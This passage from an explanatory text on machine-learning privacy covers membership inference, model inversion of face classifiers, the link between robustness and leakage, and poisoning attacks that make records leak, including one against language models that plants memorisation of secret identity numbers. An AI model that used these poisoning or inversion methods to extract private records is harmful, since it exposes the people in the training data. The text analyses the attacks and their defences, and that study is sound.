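Shared directions are also harder to find in a large training set. If 100 of 10 million documents are poisons and their features are shifted by 6, as in the earlier example, they add only about 0.0004 to the variance. The defender would have to narrow the search first, perhaps by grouping documents that contain the same rare phrase. In a group of 1,000 documents that included all 100 poisons, the poisons would add 3.24 to the variance, easily enough to stand out. An attacker could choose a common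 phrase instead, which would keep the group large. But the model would then also learn from the many clean documents that contain the phrase, so the attacker would probably need more poisons for the same effect.

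## Does resemblance mean that private training data has leaked?

Sethi and colleagues introduce the data-leak score to measure "the loss of private data", but a one-class model measures only how closely the attacks resemble legitimate data in general. Privacy usually concerns particular records, such as one customer's message, and an input can be typical of a whole collection without revealing anything about any record in it.

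Suppose again that a filter has learned from five legitimate messages with the values 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.80. The smallest region containing them runs from 0.70 to 0.80. An attacker finds both ends by probing and sends a message at the midpoint, 0.75. The message gets the best possible score and matches a training record exactly, but the match is a coincidence. Without that record, the region would still run from 0.70 to 0.80, so the filter's output would have been the same and the attacker would have sent the same message. The probing did leak the records at 0.70 and 0.80, because they are the ends of the region.

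One-class support vector machines behave similarly. Their boundary depends on the support vectors, so removing an example from the middle of the data hardly moves it, and the filter's answers reveal almost nothing about whether that example was in the training data.

Sethi and colleagues' artificial data is another example of how resemblance can occur without a leak. Anyone could draw new examples from the bell curve that produced it, and a one-class model with their settings would probably accept around 90 percent of them, although they contain nothing from the training records.

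Information about the whole population can still be confidential. A bank may not want outsiders to know what its typical approved customer looks like, and an attacker whose inputs reach the middle of the legitimate data has learned something about that. But to show that a particular record has leaked, an analyst needs evidence that the attacker would have learned less without that record in the training set.

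### Comparing training records with held-out records

An analyst can look for such evidence by randomly dividing the legitimate records into two equal sets, training the model on one and holding out the other. For each attack input, the analyst finds the nearest record in either set. If the attacks depend only on the population the records came from, the nearest record should be a training record about half the time. The sets must be the same size because with 900 training records and 100 held-out ones, the nearest record would be a training record about 90 percent of the time by chance.

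Suppose that 60 of 100 attack inputs lie nearer to a training record, where chance would give 50. If the inputs are independent, the standard deviation of the count is

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$$

so the result is two standard deviations above what chance predicts. A difference at least this large, in either direction, occurs about 6 percent of the time by chance. This is weak evidence of a leak.

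But attack inputs are rarely independent. If the attacker made ten versions of each of ten originals, and all versions of an original lie near the same record, the standard deviation is about 16, and a count of 60 is unremarkable. The analyst can allow for this with a permutation test, which keeps the attacks fixed, shuffles the labels "training" and "held-out" among the records, and counts again. If all 100 attacks surround a single record, half of the shuffles give a count of 100 and half give 0, so even a count of 100 is not evidence of a leak.

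The comparison can also miss a serious leak. If one attack input is an exact copy of a customer's record and the other 99 are unrelated to any particular record, the expected count is 50.5, compared with 50 if nothing leaked. The analyst should also examine the closest matches one by one and check whether equally close matches occur among the held-out records.

Developers who release synthetic data, which a generative model produces to replace real records, often use a similar test. They measure the distance from each synthetic record to the closest training record, and consider the release private if the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than held-out records are. *The DCR Delusion* (2025), whose title abbreviates "distance to closest record", compared this test with membership inference attacks, which are attempts to determine which records were in the training set. Datasets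 that passed the distance test were still highly vulnerable to these attacks.

Distance is an unreliable test for leaks partly because a release can reveal records without being close to them. Suppose a faulty generator copies every training record and adds 0.3 to each feature. The synthetic records may all be far from the real ones, but anyone who discovers the shift can subtract it and recover the entire training set. So although a clear excess of matches with training records is evidence of a leak, the lack of an excess doesn't show that the data is safe.

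### Membership inference

Just knowing that a record was in the training set can reveal something sensitive. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a medical trial, where taking part may reveal a person's diagnosis.

The attacker already has the record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. A model usually has a lower loss on examples it has trained on, but a low loss isn't enough to show that it trained on a particular example, because some examples are easy for any model. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, models that had trained on a picture of a ship gave it a confidence between 99.99 and 100 percent, and models that had not gave it a confidence between 99.98 and 100 percent. The picture looked so much like other ships that an attacker couldn't tell from the confidence whether a model had trained on it.

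A better attack compares the two cases for each record separately. The attacker trains many models of their own, called shadow models, half of them with the record and half without. They fit one bell curve to the losses of each half, then measure the real model's loss $\ell$ on the record and compute

$$\text{LR} = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{record in the training set})}{p(\ell \mid \text{record not in the training set})}$$

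This is the same kind of likelihood ratio as in the argument about the attacker's knowledge, but the two explanations now differ only in whether one record is present.

Tramèr and colleagues report how many members the attack finds when it wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of non-members as members. Average accuracy would hide the fact that an attack that is usually no better than guessing can still identify a few people with near certainty. On CIFAR-10 images, the attack found 7 percent of members at that false-alarm rate when it used 128 shadow models. The exposed records tend to be unusual, such as an image of a bird mislabeled as a cat. A record that closely resembles the rest of the data is normally among the safest.

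### Model inversion

In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct what one of a trained classifier's classes looks like, without having a record to check. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues recovered recognisable greyscale faces from simple face-recognition models by adjusting an image's pixels to raise the model's score for a chosen person.

With deep networks, the same search usually produces meaningless patterns. It is nearly the same search as an evasion attack on pixels, and it finds the same thing, an image that gets a high score for a class without looking like it. Current attacks avoid this by searching inside a generative model, as some evasion attacks do. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, describe the usual method. The attacker trains a generator $G$ on public photographs of other people, then looks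 for a latent code $z$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}\big(f(G(z)),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}(z)$$

where $f$ is the classifier under attack and $y$ is the person the attacker wants to see. The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident that the image shows that person. The second keeps the image plausible.

Peng and colleagues explain why the generator helps. Let $g$ be the gradient of the first term with respect to the pixels, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how each pixel changes with each number in the code. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is $J^\top g$. A small step against it changes the image by an amount proportional to

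$$-J J^\top g$$

which contains only changes that the generator can make. The generator therefore removes the parts of the gradient that would push the image off its manifold.

Those parts make up most of the gradient. Peng and colleagues measured alignment, which is the length of the gradient's projection onto the manifold's local directions divided by the gradient's full length. A random direction has an alignment of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the manifold and $d$ is the number of values in the image. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image has 12,288 values, and Stable Diffusion's autoencoder would normally compress it to 256, so a random direction would score about 0.14. Two ordinary face classifiers scored only about 0.15 and 0.18, so about 3 percent or less of the gradient's squared length lay along the manifold.

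To test whether better alignment makes inversion easier, Peng and colleagues retrained a classifier to increase it:

| Alignment | Classifier's accuracy | Reconstructions identified as the right person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.175 (ordinary training) | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

The gains are small, and the attack did worse at the highest alignment. Peng and colleagues suggest that the classifier had lost too much accuracy at that point. Since accuracy and alignment changed together, the experiment can't fully separate their effects. In another test, they left the classifier unchanged and averaged the gradient over 50 slightly cropped, flipped or rotated copies of the image. This raised the success rate against one classifier from 81.5 to 93.8 percent, so noise in the gradient seems to weaken the attack.

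What a successful inversion reveals depends on what the class contains. In face recognition, each class is one person, so a picture typical of the class shows what that person looks like. A spam filter's "legitimate" class contains everybody's mail, so inverting it would produce a message typical of the whole population rather than one belonging to a particular person.

Even with faces, the result is a likeness of the person and not necessarily a copy of a training photograph. Researchers usually score such images by how often a separate classifier, typically Inception-v3, identifies the right person. They also measure each image's distance to the nearest training photograph of that person, using features from the face-recognition network FaceNet. Neither score compares the images with held-out photographs of the same person, so neither can distinguish a copied training photograph from a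 good general likeness.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, deleted 97.8 percent of the pixels in every training photograph before training a face classifier. When they inverted that model, a separate classifier still recognised 59 percent of the reconstructed faces, compared with 63 percent for a similarly accurate model trained on whole photographs. Most of the detail in those faces must have come from the generator, because the training records didn't contain it.

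Torp and colleagues also trained a network on photographs with shuffled names, which it could learn only by memorising them. It gave the assigned name for 99.6 percent of the training photographs, but inversion failed completely. They conclude that memorisation is not what makes faces recoverable. The test is somewhat unfair to inversion, because each shuffled class mixes many people and has no common face to find. The same network would also be almost defenceless against membership inference, so a model that resists inversion can still reveal which records it was trained on. An attacker who had a photograph and its assigned name could check whether the network gave that name, which it would almost never do for a photograph it had not trained on.

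### Do robust classifiers leak more?

Adversarial training makes a classifier's predictions stable in a small neighbourhood of each training example. This could increase each example's influence on the model and so make the example easier to expose. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Liwei Song, Shokri and Mittal found that defences against adversarial examples increased the advantage of membership inference over guessing by up to 4.5 times. *Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) reported that adversarial training also made models more vulnerable to model inversion.

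Torp and colleagues studied the link starting from defences against inversion. They measured 18 face classifiers, some undefended and others with one of three defences meant to reduce how much a network retains about its inputs. Classifiers that leaked less were easier to fool with adversarial examples. A regression on accuracy with and without attacks predicted the leakage with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

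In this result, "robust" means able to withstand attacks much smaller than usual. None of the classifiers withstood attacks of the usual size, 8 brightness steps out of 255, so Torp and colleagues used much smaller ones. The largest attack for which the classifiers' results still differed changed each pixel by at most 0.0025 of the brightness range, or about 0.6 of a step, which is too little for an ordinary image file to store. A regression with four predictors can also fit 18 cases well without holding for others.

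They then ran an experiment to test whether the link is causal. They trained ten networks and chose at random five that would have an extra term in their training objective. For each photograph $x$ of person $y$, the term finds a tiny change $\delta$ that pushes the network towards another person, $y'$, and rewards the network for answering $y'$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) + \lambda\,\min_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y')$$

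This method is the reverse of adversarial training, because it teaches the network to rely on "non-robust" features, patterns that predict the right answer but are invisible to people. The share of reconstructions that the separate classifier identified fell from 84 to 6.5 percent.

Because the assignment was random, the extra term must have caused the fall. Whether non-robust features caused it is less certain, since the term also changes the gradients that the attacker follows. The network may still contain the private information but have gradients that no longer lead the attack to it.

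Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that this had happened with several other defences. They attacked the same trained classifiers using two other loss functions and a learning rate ten times higher. On FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59 for every classifier except those trained with Torp and colleagues' reversed objective.

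They also scored the same reconstructions with a second version of Inception-v3 that had undergone adversarial training. The table shows the share of reconstructions identified as the right person:

| Classifier under attack | Standard attack | Best of three attacks | Standard attack, robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82% | 97% | 46% |
| Private data used only for fine-tuning (TL-DMI) | 15% | 46% | 13% |
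| Decoy patterns built into the model (Trap-MID) | 40% | 87% | 23% |
| Negative label smoothing (NegLS) | 11% | 69% | 7% |
| Adversarial training, smaller changes | 68% | 84% | 93% |
| Adversarial training, larger changes | 43% | 63% | 90% |
| Reversed adversarial training | 6% | 6% | 4% |

The first two columns use the ordinary evaluator. The defence with decoy patterns, for example, leaked more under the adapted attacks than the undefended classifier did under the standard attack. Researchers had wrongly assumed that a defence protected privacy because one attack failed, just as they had assumed that detectors worked because weak attacks failed.

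The last column makes it hard to say whether adversarial training increases leakage. By the standard evaluator, the adversarially trained classifiers leaked less than the undefended one, but by the robust evaluator they leaked about twice as much. The robust evaluator may be better at detecting visible facial structure, as Smith and colleagues suggest. It may also give higher scores to images from classifiers trained the way it was. The FaceNet distances don't settle the question. For the standard attack, the undefended classifier's distance was 0.81, which falls between the 0.76 and 0.85 of the adversarially trained ones. Ratings by people who compared the reconstructions with real photographs would be better evidence.

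Smith and colleagues argue that robustness predicts leakage across many more defences than Torp and colleagues had claimed. The original regression predicted leakage from these other models poorly, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.32. A regression refitted to the same kinds of defence reached 0.60 on the other models under the standard attack, and 0.74 with the adapted attacks and the robust evaluator, so much of the improvement came before they changed the attack or the evaluator. Peng and colleagues' alignment score predicted leakage much less well, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.09.

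These regressions show correlations across models that differ in many ways besides robustness. The direct evidence for a causal link comes from the experiment with the reversed objective, which made networks less robust and greatly reduced inversion. The adapted attacks didn't undo that reduction, so it is less likely that inversion fell only because the attack failed. But all three attacks use the network's own gradients. An attacker might do better by training an ordinary copy of the network on the original's outputs for public photographs, then inverting the copy. All of this evidence comes from images, mostly faces, so we can conclude little from it about tables or text.

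### Poisoning that makes records leak

An attacker who can add examples to the training set can make it easier to detect whether someone else's record is in it. Tramèr and colleagues do this by adding copies of the target record with a wrong label. The copies lower the model's confidence in the right label, so the real record, if present, looks like an outlier and has much more influence on the model. Correctly labelled copies don't help, because they make the model confident about the record whether or not the original is there.

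With 16 such copies, the picture of the ship received a confidence of 0.4 to 28.5 percent when the original was in the training set and 0 to 2.4 percent when it was not. Any confidence above 2.4 percent now meant that the picture was a member of the training set. Across 250 CIFAR-10 images, eight copies of each raised the share of members found from 7 to 59 percent, with the false-alarm rate still at 0.1 percent.

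The effect was greatest on records that had been safe because they resembled the rest of the data. For the 5 percent of images hardest to attack, four copies raised the share found from 0.1 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 43 percent.

The attacker doesn't need the exact record either. When Tramèr and colleagues replaced the target with a similar-looking picture, both for the poisoned copies and for the later test, the share of members found fell by a factor of less than 1.6. This makes the attack more practical but a positive result harder to interpret, because the attacker may sometimes wrongly conclude that the target was a member when the training data contained only another person's similar record.

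*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) applies poisoning to language models. The attacker knows the format of a private record, such as a form with an identity number, but has never seen the number. The poisoned examples make the model treat similar but incorrect numbers as unlikely. As a result, when the model trains on the real record, it memorises the number instead of learning what such numbers generally look like. In tests with artificial secrets, most of the poisoned models became likely to produce the secret when given the text around it, with little loss of performance on other tasks. Most of the models were small by current standards, and the researchers trained on the same data for 20 rounds, which encourages memorisation.

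The main defence against both attacks is differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect the trained model. The probability of any outcome of training may change by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ when one record is added or removed. This also limits membership inference:

$$\text{share of members found} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, no attack can find more than about 0.27 percent of members, even if the training data has been poisoned. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about 22,000, and the bound no longer rules out anything at that false-alarm rate. In practice, developers use a slightly weaker guarantee that allows a small extra probability of failure.

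Developers usually obtain the guarantee for a neural network by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise. Tramèr and colleagues tested capping each example's loss, which is simpler but provides no guarantee. A moderate cap weakened the poisoning considerably but hardly affected ordinary membership inference. A very strict cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to guessing, but it lowered the model's accuracy from 91 to 87 percent. Even with the strict cap, poisoning could still triple the attack's success.

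Al Mamun and colleagues report that differentially private training stopped the model from producing the secret directly. They then ranked possible secrets by how much the model's loss rose when they altered each one slightly, and claim that this method gets around differential privacy. Their results don't support so broad a claim, because the true secret ranked first only when the noise was so small that they list $\varepsilon$ as infinite, which means that training provided no differential privacy guarantee.

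At $\varepsilon = 10$, the secret was among the top 100 candidates, but its score was 0.67 standard deviations below the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about three quarters of the candidates ranked above it, so there were at most about 130 candidates, and a place in the top 100 is very weak evidence of a leak. The test also used only one small model, GPT-2 Small, and the published ranking covers a single secret.

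Their results do show that the protection can make a model's predictions much worse. The loss of the model with $\varepsilon = 10$ corresponds to a perplexity of about 120, compared with about 2 for the model with almost no noise. A developer who needs a useful model may therefore add so little noise that the guarantee is worthless.

The guarantee also applies to each record separately, but a person or a secret may appear in many records. If a training set contains 100 photographs of someone and each has a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guarantee for the person weakens to $\varepsilon = 10$. This matters for inversion, which draws on what the photographs have in common.

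Differential privacy is not meant to hide what a population looks like. An attacker who probes a differentially private spam filter could still learn what typical legitimate mail looks like, and the data-leak score could be as high as it would be without differential privacy.
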